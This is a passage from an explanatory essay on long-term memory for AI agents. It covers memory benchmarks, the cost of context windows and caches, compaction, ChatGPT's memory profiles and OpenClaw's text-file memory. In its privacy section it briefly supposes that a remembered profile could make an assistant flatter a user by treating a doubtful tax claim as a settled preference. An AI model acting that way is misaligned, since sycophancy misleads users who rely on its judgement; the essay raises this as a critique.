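| Mem0, April 2026 | 92 | 80 | – |

Some of the spread reflects newer versions of the products, but much of it must come from the testing. The score for reading everything, which involves no memory product, still differed by about 15 points between two tables. Hebb Mind's developers also couldn't reproduce Mem0's 92 percent with the test code Mem0 had published. Mem0 responds to the comparison with reading everything by arguing, in *State of AI Agent Memory 2026*, that a system needing 26,000 tokens for every query is too expensive to be practical in a product. That objection is fair, but in making it Mem0 concedes the point about accuracy.

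*We audited LoCoMo*, by penfieldlabs, reports that the answer key is also flawed: 99 of its 1,540 reference answers are wrong, and the judging model accepted up to 63 percent of deliberately wrong answers. If that many reference answers are wrong, a system that answered every question correctly should score about 93.6 percent. Yet Mem0's leaderboard lists claims of 94.7 percent for Zep and 96.1 percent for ZeroMemory. Scores that high depend more on the judge than on the systems' memory, and differences of a few points between vendors mean very little.

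### A longer quiz

Zep prefers *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a harder test with 500 questions, each with its own history of chats between a user and an assistant. The standard history is about 115,000 tokens long, and a longer version is 1.5 million. The important facts come up in passing, as when a user asks for help with car insurance and reveals having just bought a car. Some questions test whether the system recognizes that a fact has changed, which LoCoMo doesn't test. Others ask about things the user never mentioned, and the system should say that it doesn't know.

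Retrieval improves scores on this test, at least for older models. GPT-4o answered 92 percent of the questions correctly when Wu and colleagues gave it only the sessions that contained the answer, but 64 percent when it had to read the whole 115,000-token history. Perfect retrieval would therefore have raised its score by 28 points. Real systems now achieve much of that gain. *Beyond Recall* (2026) reports published scores from 68 to 85 percent. The audit by penfieldlabs cites one example, a system from the software company Mastra that raised GPT-4o's score from 60 percent to 84.

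The experiments also showed what a store should contain. Many products reduce each conversation to a list of facts. When Wu and colleagues did this, the answers mostly got worse because the lists left out details needed for later questions. Questions that combined several sessions were the exception. It worked better to store each exchange in full and add the extracted facts only to the text being searched. This raised the share of needed evidence found in the ten best matches from 69 to 78 percent. Emergence AI's *State of the Art Results in Agentic Memory* describes a cruder method that also did well. The company searched for matching remarks, then loaded the full text of every conversation that contained one. GPT-4o scored 76 to 78 percent with this method, about the same as o3, a stronger model, when it read everything.

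Retrieval from much larger stores remains difficult. On BEAM, another test of long-term memory, Mem0 reports that its own system scores 64 percent with histories of one million tokens and 49 percent with ten million.

### Tasks that depend on earlier sessions

In office work, unlike in a quiz, an agent must decide for itself what to look for, and a wrong answer has consequences. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested agents on 701 tasks, each a chain of sessions in which later steps depend on earlier ones. In one kind of task, the agent buys six products that have to be compatible with each other. In another, it plans a trip for a group whose members join one at a time and make requests such as a hotel rated higher than Rebecca's. The rest involve web searches that add one condition after another, and derivations in mathematics or physics, taken from research papers,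 in which each result builds on the previous ones.

Agents that scored nearly perfectly on LoCoMo did badly here. An agent running on GPT-5-mini did best with a plain search over embeddings, completing an average of 20 percent of the tasks across the five subject areas. It completed 16 percent with its whole history in the context window, and 12 to 14 percent with dedicated memory products, including Mem0 and Letta, the successor to MemGPT. No agent planned any of the group trips correctly.

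Two of the travel cases show the strength and the weakness of selective memory. In one, a traveler wanted a breakfast priced within 10 percent of Rebecca's lunch. Letta gave the agent about 3,000 characters of notes, including the price of the lunch, and the agent chose correctly. An agent with the full 20,000-character history picked a restaurant at less than half the price. In the other case, Letta's notes left out the trip's date and starting point. The agent searched for flights from New York in March 2026, but the group was leaving from St. Petersburg in March 2022.

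*Beyond Semantic Organization* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results on MemoryArena so far. Its system, MAGE, records the agent's work as a tree and doesn't search it by similarity. When a stage is finished, MAGE replaces it with a summary, which the model checks against the record. If the model finds a mistake, the agent returns to the point before the mistake and starts a new branch. The context window contains the summaries along the current branch, the latest steps in full and short hints about what failed elsewhere. Chen and colleagues compared MAGE with six other retrieval and memory systems, including MemoRAG, which has a small model suggest what to search for. All of them used the same mid-sized model, Qwen3.6-27B.

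| Percent of tasks completed | Shopping | Travel | Web search | Mathematics | Physics | All 701 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the window | 33 | 5 | 48 | 40 | 65 | 29 |
| MemoRAG | 21 | 5 | 42 | 45 | 65 | 24 |
| Mem0 | 19 | 3 | 35 | 40 | 55 | 20 |
| MAGE | 39 | 15 | 57 | 43 | 65 | 36 |

The agent did worse at shopping and web search with ordinary retrieval than with its whole history, and about the same in mathematics. With MAGE, it did better than with its whole history and used less than half as many tokens. But part of MAGE's advantage comes from catching errors. When Chen and colleagues switched off the step that checks summaries, success fell from 39 to 33 percent in shopping and from 15 to 10 percent in travel. More careful checking would probably help even an agent with a perfect memory.

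The choice of model seems to matter more than the choice of memory. With its whole history in the window, GPT-5-mini completed 1 percent of the shopping tasks and 6 percent of the web searches in tests by He and colleagues. Qwen3.6-27B completed 33 and 48 percent in tests by Chen and colleagues. The two teams may have set up their agents differently, so the model may not account for the whole difference, but no memory system in either study made a difference of that size. *Harness the Memory* (2026) tested many kinds of store with a very small model, and all of them scored between 2.6 and 4 percent on group travel, even with partial credit. *MemoryLake on MemoryArena* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a vendor's study of its own product, also used GPT-5-mini and reports an average of 20.5 percent for that product against 13.6 percent for the best competitor. The product's lead over Mem0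 in mathematics is one research paper out of 40. None of these studies used the strongest models of late 2026, which would presumably do better.

Newer tests resemble office work even more closely. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) preserves both the agent's memory and the state of its applications between sessions. If the agent files a document in the wrong place on Monday, the document will still be there on Tuesday.

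### When the search misses

A shopping task in MemoryArena shows that an agent can store a fact and still fail to retrieve it. The agent had bought a television and then a compact soundbar, and now needed a wall mount for the television. The instructions said that a compact soundbar requires an articulating mount and rules out a low-profile one. The agent's keyword search of its memory returned the compatibility rules and a list of mounts, but not the record of the soundbar purchase. Without that record, the agent couldn't tell which rule applied, and it bought a low-profile mount. The same model bought the right mount when it had its whole history in context.

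The purchase record was in the store, but a request for a wall mount looks much more like other text about wall mounts than like the receipt for a soundbar. A better embedding wouldn't necessarily help, because the request and the receipt have different meanings. A rule about compatibility connects them, and the agent would have to think of that rule first, then search again for the soundbar.

Corrections cause a different problem. Suppose the studio has moved to London, and yesterday the bookkeeper typed, "They've moved, so it's pounds from now on." That message mentions neither the studio nor invoices, so its relevance to a request for the studio's invoice might be only 0.1. With a recency of 0.9 and an importance of 0.5, it scores 1.5, so the outdated note about euros still ranks higher, at 1.61. Doubling the weight on recency would put the correction ahead, at 2.4 against 1.72, but no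 single setting suits both cases, because the extra weight would also push every standing preference further below yesterday's talk about logos.

One remedy is to replace the old note when the correction arrives. A stored embedding doesn't change until someone updates or removes it, according to a freeCodeCamp tutorial. To replace the right note, the software has to recognize that "they" are the studio and that pounds replace euros, and it can get this wrong. When Wu and colleagues tested ChatGPT's memory feature in August 2024, it tended to overwrite crucial information as a chat went on. Keeping both notes, with dates, is safer, but then the search has to find both.

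### Ten facts at once

Small gaps in recall add up within a single job, as they do over 20 invoices. A year-end statement for the studio might depend on its currency, discount, tax number and seven other details. If each search has an independent 90 percent chance of finding its fact, the agent will find all ten only about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). A system can therefore score well on single questions and still miss something in most of its jobs.

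In practice, failures tend to cluster, so the chance of getting everything right is higher than this arithmetic implies. The shopping results allow a rough check. With the whole history in view, Qwen3.6-27B got 76 percent of individual purchases right. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have got all six purchases right 19 percent of the time, but it did so 33 percent of the time. Evidently, some tasks were easy throughout and others hard throughout. These mistakes were not only failures of memory, but missed searches probably cluster too. For instance, if the bookkeeper wrote the studio's ten details in one note, the agent would find all of them or none.

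Another way to raise the odds of finding the needed evidence is to retrieve more text. In the best setup for single exchanges that Wu and colleagues tried, the five closest matches contained 64 percent of the needed evidence and the ten closest contained 78 percent. Strong models handle the extra text better than weak ones. GPT-4o kept improving with more than 20,000 tokens of retrieved text, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B got sharply worse beyond 3,000. The extreme version of this approach is to load everything, which works only if the window is large enough and the model can use what is in it.

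### With the right text in the window

Retrieval has nearly solved the lookup of plainly stated facts when the request indicates what to look for. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) found that this kind of recall held up as conversations grew longer, while recall of facts scattered over time declined steadily. Performance collapsed on questions where something said earlier should shape the answer but isn't asked about directly. *Beyond Recall* makes a related criticism of LongMemEval, where every answer was explicitly stated in the conversation. A system can top that ranking and still fail to capture how a particular person reasons. An assistant for a bookkeeper can look up an amount in euros more easily than it can infer, from a year of her corrections, that she would never chase the studio for a late payment in August.

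He and colleagues also tested how much a nearly perfect memory would help. They gave GPT-5-mini the correct results of all the earlier steps and short summaries of how to do the work, so that it had little left to search for. Success in mathematics rose from 26 to 42 percent, but success in web search rose only from 6 to 11 percent, in travel from 0 to 5 percent, and in shopping from 1 to less than 3 percent. Even these gains overstate what memory contributes, because supplying the correct results also fixed any mistakes the agent had made in earlier steps.

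This counts against the missing-piece argument, at least for GPT-5-mini. If memory were all that held the model back, supplying the contents of a good memory should have made it much better at shopping, but it hardly helped. The argument, however, is about models that already have the other abilities a job requires, and GPT-5-mini clearly doesn't. The same experiment with one of today's strongest models would be a much fairer test.

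## Context windows of a million tokens

A search can miss the record an agent needs, as it did when the shopping agent bought the wrong wall mount. Software that loads every earlier transcript into each new session avoids this problem. It still has to keep the transcripts on disk, but nobody has to decide what to save or search for it later. If context windows grow large enough, the rest of the memory software might become unnecessary. Before writing an invoice, the billing agent would reread everything the bookkeeper had told it.

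### Fast growth, then a plateau

GPT-3, from 2020, could take in 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. By the end of 2023 the leading models had reached 128,000 to 200,000 tokens, and in February 2024 Google announced a million for Gemini 1.5. OpenAI reached a million with GPT-4.1 in April 2025. Its later GPT-5.2 had a window of 400,000 tokens, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*, and GPT-5.4, in March 2026, had slightly over a million.

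The context windows of the leading models grew about five hundredfold in four years, but have stayed near a million tokens in the nearly three years since. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a page in a software directory, lists that model's window as 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input can take up 922,000. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* and TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon* each list a window of a million. Some models have had larger advertised windows, including a version of Gemini 1.5 with two million.

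Products can also offer less context than the models they run on. In *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to*, Simons (2026) reported that a couple of users had complained that chats in Google's Gemini app lost earlier messages well before the million tokens Google advertises for its paid plans.

### What a full window costs

Attention is the step in which a model works out which earlier tokens matter for the next one. In each layer of the model, every token gets three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The model compares the newest token's query with the key of each earlier token, much as search software compares embeddings, and converts the results into weights that add up to 1. It then adds up the values in proportion to these weights. For a query q, keys kᵢ and values vᵢ, each with d numbers:

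weight of token i = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) ÷ Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

output = Σᵢ (weight of token i) × vᵢ

When the billing agent reaches the currency on an invoice, it can therefore give a large weight to the word "euros" 600,000 tokens back. But the model has to compare every token with all the earlier ones, so a text of n tokens requires about n²/2 comparisons each time the model applies attention. That is 50 million comparisons for 10,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million.

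The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change when new text arrives, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again. This saves a great deal of computation but takes up memory. Consider a model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer (parallel copies of the mechanism, each with its own keys and values), 128 numbers in each key or value, and 2 bytes per number:

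80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes per token

A million tokens would need about 328 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's H100, a common chip for running large models, has 80 gigabytes. One bookkeeper with a full window would therefore fill the memory of more than four H100s, in addition to the chips that hold the model's weights.

The more memory each session takes, the fewer sessions a machine can serve at once. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect for three open models on rented H100s in *You don't need long context*. With a window of 256,000 tokens instead of 16,000, each generated token cost 7 times as much for Qwen 3 Coder Next, 5.6 times for Kimi K2.6 and 3.6 times for GLM 5.2.

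Developers have found ways to reduce the memory and computation that long contexts require. In many recent models, most layers attend only to nearby tokens. In Step 3.7 Flash, for example, three of every four layers attend only to the latest 512 tokens, and the fourth attends to the whole context. If the model in the calculation above followed this pattern, 60 of its 80 layers would store almost nothing, and the cache for a million tokens would shrink to about 82 gigabytes. In another kind of sparse attention, a quick scoring step picks a limited number of earlier tokens, perhaps 2,000, and the model applies full attention only to those. This reduces the computation for each new token, but the software usually still has to store the whole cache in case a later token needs a different part of it. The scoring step can also pick the wrong tokens, just as a search of external memory can return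 the wrong entries.

Providers also keep the cache between requests, so resending an agent's transcript doesn't cost full price each time. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges $8 per million tokens of new input and 40 cents per million tokens of cached input. Text costs $10 per million tokens when it is first stored in the cache for 30 minutes, or $20 for 12 hours. According to TrustList, all these prices double when a request has more than 272,000 input tokens. Anthropic lists a single price for Claude Fable 5.2, and TrustList found no surcharge for long inputs to Gemini 4 Neon.

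| Cost of reading 900,000 tokens once | As new input | From the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7.20 | $0.18 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $14.40 | $0.72 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $2.70 | $0.14 |

Over a morning of 100 steps, input for an agent with 900,000 tokens in its window would cost $1,440 on GPT-6.2 Astra without caching, or about $89 if the cache lasted all morning. Caching helps less with occasional work. If the bookkeeper asks for a single invoice the next day, after the cache has expired, rereading everything costs $14.40, while reading a 500-token note about the studio costs less than half a cent.

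Still, prices are falling quickly. Cached input for OpenAI's top model fell from $1 to 40 cents per million tokens with the November release (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*). For valuable work, cost is already a weak objection to long contexts, and the model's ability to use what it reads matters more.

### A language learned from one book

Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5 contains the best-known evidence that a model can learn from material in its context window. The researchers tested the model on Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online, which it could hardly have learned in training. They put a 500-page reference grammar, a word list and about 400 translated sentences in the context window, about 250,000 tokens in all, and compared the model's translations with those of a person who had learned from the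 same material. The model did about as well as the person when translating from English into Kalamang, but the person did better when translating from Kalamang into English.

This is a problem for Patel's saxophone analogy, at least for skills that consist of working with text. The model did the task fairly well after reading the instructions, without any practice. However, a linguist had already turned her observations of Kalamang speakers into an orderly book with examples. An office's record of its dealings with the studio is more like the linguist's raw field recordings. Most of it is irrelevant, some of it is out of date, and nobody has written down the rules.

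The model would also have to reread the book in every session. At current prices for Claude Fable 5.2, each reading would cost $2, or 5 cents if the book were cached.

### Finding a fact and following a story

Early tests of long contexts found serious weaknesses. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) showed that models were much worse at finding information in the middle of a long text than at its beginning or end. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that this pattern appeared in models with windows from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. It also cites "Context Rot", a 2025 report by the database company Chroma, which tested 18 leading models and found that their performance declined well before they reached their advertised limits.

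NoLiMa, another test from 2025, removed a shortcut found in most earlier tests, where the question shared words with the sentence that answered it. In NoLiMa, the text might say that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question would be which character has been to Dresden. GPT-4o's score fell from 99 percent with short texts to 70 percent at 32,000 tokens, and most of the other models fell below half of their short-text scores. The shopping agent missed the same kind of connection between a wall mount and a soundbar.

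One possible reason for the decline is that the weights in the attention formula add up to 1, so irrelevant tokens take weight away from the relevant one. Suppose "euros" gets a score of 10 inside the exponential and every other token gets 0. Then "euros" receives 69 percent of the weight among 10,000 other tokens but only 2 percent among a million. With a million other tokens, a score of 16 would raise its share to 90 percent. Real models combine many such calculations, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why length can hurt and why better training might help.

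Training seems to have fixed most of the problem for simple recall. In one of OpenAI's tests, a very long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, and the model has to reproduce its reply to a particular one. BestHub's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context*, quoting figures from Anthropic, reports that in early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78 percent at a million tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 37 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 26 percent. Later that year, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 96 percent for the new model on conversations of 512,000 to a million tokens, compared with 74 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model made no mistakes on conversations half that long.

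But an employee does more with the past than look things up. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on two other abilities, state tracking and pattern learning. State tracking means working out how things stand after a long series of changes. In one task, 100 tables each have five cups with three balls hidden under them. The text describes a series of swaps, and the model has to say where the balls on a particular table ended up. Pattern learning means inferring habits from many examples, such as predicting a chess player's next move from a long record of that player's games.

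With 512,000 tokens of input, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and other strong models had near-perfect recall. Yet on the cups and two similar tasks, they often did no better than simple guessing strategies. Across all the tasks, some models lost as much as 80 percent of their performance between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. The decline in pattern learning is the more surprising result, because extra examples should make a habit easier to recognize. Performance sometimes improved at first but fell as the input grew longer.

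The billing agent would need both abilities. It has to track the studio's balance through a year of invoices, payments and corrections, and it has to learn from the bookkeeper's behavior that she never chases the studio in August. But Yen and colleagues told the models not to write code, whereas a real agent could keep the balance in a spreadsheet, which would help much less with the bookkeeper's habits. The tests also didn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which may well do better.

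*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found a similar contrast in models from early 2026, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Several did well on basic questions about texts of 128,000 tokens or more, but their performance collapsed as the questions got harder.

Extending the window may even make a model worse in other ways. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) compared long-context and short-context versions of two open model families, Phi-3 and OLMo 3. The long-context versions did significantly worse in 20 of 23 comparisons. These are fairly small models, and larger companies may have found ways to avoid the trade-off.

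### How many tokens a working year takes

Even a model that used its whole context window perfectly would need a window big enough for the job. Suppose the bookkeeper works 225 days a year. Each workday she reads for two hours at 240 words a minute, talks with people for one hour at 150 words a minute, and writes 2,000 words. That is 39,800 words a day. At 1.33 tokens per word, the rate Belcak and colleagues use for English, she takes in or produces about 53,000 tokens a day and 12 million a year.

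An agent's own record could be much longer. When Belcak and colleagues had agents fix software problems, the median transcript was 18,000 to 32,000 tokens long, depending on the model. An agent that completed 20 such tasks a day at 25,000 tokens each would produce half a million tokens. Work on a screen could require even more. The last row of the table is based on a screenshot every ten seconds for eight hours a day, at 1,000 tokens each.

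| Record | Tokens per year | Time to fill a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| What the bookkeeper reads, hears, says and writes | 12 million | 19 working days |
| An agent's transcripts from 20 software tasks a day | 113 million | 2 working days |
| Screenshots every ten seconds | 648 million | under 3 hours |

These figures are rough, and other reasonable assumptions could change the first by a factor of two or three. On these estimates, today's windows would hold only about a month of the bookkeeper's work. Patel thought a large enough window might hold six months of experience, which would take about six million tokens. A full year would need a key-value cache of nearly four terabytes for the 80-layer model described above.

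The bookkeeper doesn't remember her year word for word either, and most of it isn't worth keeping. If only a twelfth of the text mattered, that part would fit into a million tokens. But someone would have to choose what to keep, which a large window was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Compaction

A single long job can exceed an agent's context window. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the harness (the software around a model that supplies its tools, instructions and stored notes) prompts the model to summarize its progress once the transcript reaches a set length. The harness then starts a new conversation containing the original task and the summary.

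This works surprisingly well. Belcak and colleagues tried it on six kinds of long tasks, with conversation limits of 8,000 to 48,000 tokens. Compared with keeping the full history, Claude Opus 4.5 lost at most 3.7 percentage points and GPT-5.6 Sol at most 3.3, and in many cases the scores went up. Even when the harness started a new conversation after every action, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 82 percent of the problems in a standard software test, compared with 84 percent with its full history.

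The same researchers also tested tasks with very long documents, which they stored as files that the agent could search and read in parts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 1 and 31 points higher this way than with the full text in its window. On MemoryArena, however, agents with ordinary retrieval usually did worse than agents with their whole history. The difference may be that an agent reading files can follow up on what it finds and search again, whereas much memory software searches once and passes on the closest matches. If so, a good retrieval method could work better than a full window even when everything fits.

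The results on compaction are less reassuring for office work than they look. With GPT-5.6 Sol, half of the full histories in the software test were about 18,000 tokens or shorter, and nothing in them depended on what had happened a month before. Belcak and colleagues themselves describe a case where compaction is bound to fail. An agent records thousands of coin tosses and later has to report one of them, but no short summary can contain them all.

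Repeated compaction makes the losses worse, because each new summary also condenses the previous one. A year of the bookkeeper's work would require about 13 compactions, one every 900,000 tokens. If a detail had a 95 percent chance of surviving each one, it would have about an even chance of surviving the year. A good summary would presumably keep the studio's currency every time, but it is much harder to know in January that a passing remark about August will matter later.

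Belcak and colleagues suggest keeping the full record outside the window and letting the agent look up what the summary left out. Companies that sell million-token windows have begun to do something similar. According to OpenAI, compaction can drop details such as why an attempted fix failed. In Codex, its coding product, GPT-6 Astra can therefore keep notes across windows and search earlier windows for anything missing from the notes. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 uses its own notes to improve its work on tasks that run to millions of tokens.

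## Personal assistants that remember their users

Coding agents write notes to get through a single long job, while consumer assistants write them so that users don't have to reintroduce themselves in every chat. ChatGPT has done this since 2024, and its memory now serves hundreds of millions of people. OpenClaw, a free program that spread quickly in early 2026, combined a much simpler memory with round-the-clock operation and access to its owner's email and files. If memory is what turns a capable model into a useful helper, we should see that in these two products.

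### ChatGPT's memory since 2024

OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* announced the first version of ChatGPT's memory in February 2024, and the feature launched in April. ChatGPT wrote short notes into a list of "saved memories" during the chat, but usually only after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". OpenAI's 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, compares this to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. If the bookkeeper had mentioned in passing that the studio pays in euros, ChatGPT might well have saved nothing. The notes also went out of date.

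In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past chats, using a method it calls dreaming. A background process reviews the chat history and saves what seems useful, so users no longer have to ask it to remember things. Paying users got this first, and free users got a lighter version in June with only short-term continuity. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal* describes a January 2026 update that made ChatGPT better at finding details in old chats.

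In June 2026 OpenAI began to replace the list of saved memories with a version of dreaming that works on its own. Before that, dreaming had only supplemented the list. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile with sections such as work, hobbies and travel. Dreaming, which runs in the background, also updates the profile as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip.

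A new chat can draw on this profile, past chats, the user's standing instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT looks for personal context only when that seems likely to improve the answer, and it may list the sources it used below the reply. If the user simply asks for the studio's March invoice, ChatGPT might therefore not look for the currency.

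Users can correct their profile summary, tell ChatGPT not to mention a topic again, or turn memory off. They can also open a temporary chat, which adds nothing to memory and can run without using existing memories.

Claude's users can open its memory files, but ChatGPT users see only a summary, which OpenAI says may omit things the assistant can still use. A bookkeeper using Claude could check its files for a line about euros. With ChatGPT, she couldn't rule out a memory about euros just because the summary didn't mention them. Google's Gemini can also draw on past chats, and on Gmail and other Google services if the user connects them. The website Glasp reports that Anthropic has released a background upkeep feature for agents, also called dreaming.

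### Better recall, unknown value

OpenAI tested the 2024, 2025 and 2026 versions of ChatGPT's memory on prompts that depend on something the user said earlier. According to The Decoder, ChatGPT used the right facts in 41.5 percent of cases with the 2024 version, 67.9 percent with the 2025 version and 82.8 percent with the 2026 version. Its score for following the user's preferences rose from 31.4 to 71.3 percent. On prompts where the right answer changes over time, its score rose from 52.2 percent in 2025 to 75.1 percent in 2026.

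These gains are large, but they show only that the better versions remember more. OpenAI's announcement compares the three versions with each other and includes no ablation that measures what memory is worth to users. It doesn't report whether people with memory finish their work sooner or keep their subscriptions longer than people without it. The company was in a good position to measure this, since it released the new version in stages, starting with paying users in the United States.

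The announcement includes a few pairs of replies with and without memory. In one, a user asks what to buy so that their camera can control the flash automatically underwater. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a long general checklist. With memory, it uses stored details of the user's camera, housing and two flashes to name a part that fits. The second answer is clearly better, but the user could have got nearly the same one by typing the names of those four pieces of equipment. Personal chats often need no more background than that, in which case memory adds little. It would help more if the user couldn't recall the model numbers.

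Another pair shows that memory can make an answer worse. A user who has come home to California asks for takeout that is still open. ChatGPT relies on an old note and recommends a McDonald's in Singapore, where it is 5:19 a.m. on Sunday. An assistant with no memory would probably have asked where the user was.

Whether an unreliable memory is worth having depends on what its mistakes cost. Suppose a correct memory saves one minute and an outdated one takes *c* minutes to notice and repair. If a share *p* of the memories are correct, the user gains on average as long as

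p × 1 > (1 − p) × c, which means c < p ÷ (1 − p)

If a correct memory saves one minute, the 2025 version, at 52 percent accuracy, saves time overall only if the average mistake takes less than about 1.1 minutes to fix. At 75 percent, the limit is 3 minutes. A bad restaurant recommendation falls within that limit, but an invoice in the wrong currency does not. If a bookkeeper needs half an hour to apologize and correct the invoice, memory has to be right more than about 97 percent of the time for the bookkeeper to save any time. OpenAI presumably chose difficult prompts, so everyday accuracy should be higher than 75 percent, but it may still be far too low for accounts.

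### Privacy and agreement

Within weeks of the 2025 change, the programmer Simon Willison objected to having a profile he hadn't asked for (*I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, 2025). Removing a fact from such a profile can take several steps. Telling ChatGPT not to mention it leaves the source in place. Deleting a chat may leave a saved memory that came from it, and deleting the memory leaves the chat. To remove a fact completely, OpenAI tells users to delete both, along with any copies in the summary, archived chats, stored files and connected apps. The company may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

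Remembered details can also leave the chat. For example, ChatGPT may add a user's location or diet to a web search. OpenAI may also use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user turns that setting off. It doesn't use data from business accounts this way by default. In OpenAI's healthcare product, the improved memory is off by default, and OpenAI tells customers not to enter patient data when using the feature because its agreement on protecting such data doesn't cover it.

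The bookkeeper's case shows a gap in these controls. Most of the sensitive facts in her chats concern her clients, such as who pays late and who is about to lose a contract. She can review and delete these facts, but her clients can't and may not know the profile exists.

A profile might also make an assistant too agreeable. A model that knows its user's opinions can match them more easily than one that has to guess. Suppose the bookkeeper has argued in several chats that the studio may deduct the owner's car as a business expense. An assistant that remembers this could treat the claim as a settled preference when it should question it. OpenAI's three measures wouldn't reveal the problem, because they test whether ChatGPT uses what it knows about a person and don't include cases where it should disagree. An assistant that gave in too readily could score well on following preferences.

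### OpenClaw's text files

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger published OpenClaw in November 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot. It is a harness that connects an external model, such as Claude, to messaging apps, including WhatsApp and Telegram, and to the tools on its owner's computer.

OpenClaw stores its memory in ordinary text files that the owner can open in any editor. OpenClaw's *Memory* (January 2026) describes the only two kinds of file it used when it became popular. The agent kept a daily log and read that day's and the previous day's entries at the start of each session. It could also keep a file of long-term memories, which it loaded only in private chats with its owner. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes the larger set of files it uses now. The examples in the table are invented.

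| File | What the billing agent might write there | When the model gets it |
|---|---|---|
| USER.md | "Keep messages short. Ask before sending anything to a client." | At the start of a session |
| MEMORY.md | "The studio wants its invoices in euros." | At the start of a session |
| Daily notes | "Sent the March invoice. The studio asked about the logo." | Today's and yesterday's when a new session starts, older ones by search |
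| DREAMS.md | A summary of what the background process changed | Written for people to review |

This design makes failures easier to trace than in ChatGPT. If an invoice comes out in dollars, the bookkeeper can open MEMORY.md and see whether the line about euros is there. But when MEMORY.md grows too long, OpenClaw loads only a shortened copy, which may leave that line out even though the full file still has it.

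OpenClaw has its own version of dreaming, which promotes material from the daily notes to long-term memory. A note must score well enough, and the agent must have recalled it often and for a variety of requests. These rules favor facts that come up every week, such as the studio's currency, so a tax deadline that matters once a year may stay in an old daily note, where the agent has to search for it. The program also gives the agent a chance to save anything important from the conversation before compaction.

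### Running all day with access to everything

OpenClaw can act when nobody has written to it. The software wakes the agent about every 30 minutes, according to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, and owners can also schedule particular tasks. An essay published by O'Reilly gives the example of an agent that checks email at six every morning and drafts replies before its owner is up. The writer's own agent, Jarvis, wrote and deployed code and ran the daily team meetings. For such tasks, OpenClaw needs access to email accounts, calendars, files, the browser and the command line.

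Memory matters more when an agent runs on a schedule, because nobody is there at six in the morning to tell it which client is in a hurry. Each wake-up also costs money, even when the agent has nothing to do. If each one sends 10,000 tokens to Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million, 48 wake-ups a day cost $3.84, or about $115 a month.

### A steep rise and a steep fall

OpenClaw gained 60,000 stars in 72 hours on GitHub, where programmers share code, according to United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine*. A star is a kind of bookmark, so the number measures interest and is weak evidence of use. On February 15, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and would hand the project to an independent foundation (Willison, 2026).

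Interest in OpenClaw peaked in March. 虎嗅网's *OpenClaw 2.0发布难阻用户流失，龙虾之父困于浪潮* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that visits to OpenClaw's GitHub page fell from about 28.8 million at the peak to 14.2 million in April and below 10 million by the end of August. New stars fell from 5,900 a day in February and March to about 800 a week, a drop of roughly 98 percent. In February, people in China were paid to install OpenClaw in strangers' homes, and by April people were being paid to remove it.

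Figures for use conflict. In July the nonprofit OpenClaw Foundation claimed that 4.5 million new "claws" were appearing every week, without defining a claw. According to 虎嗅网, weekly downloads peaked at just over 1.5 million in mid-March and then fell back to their level before the boom. The foundation may be counting temporary copies or versions that other companies host. Neither number measures how many people kept an agent running for months, which matters most for a product whose memory is supposed to grow more valuable with time. Steinberger said in August that he had stopped using OpenClaw, though he blamed exhaustion from bug reports and security incidents.

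On August 31 the project released OpenClaw 2.0, which has simpler installation, better memory and tighter security. It also lets several people work with one agent. Franzen (2026) interprets this as a move toward business customers in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*. Reliability had been a problem from the start. In *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success*, Osawa and Drew describe volunteers struggling to keep up with demands on an experimental project.

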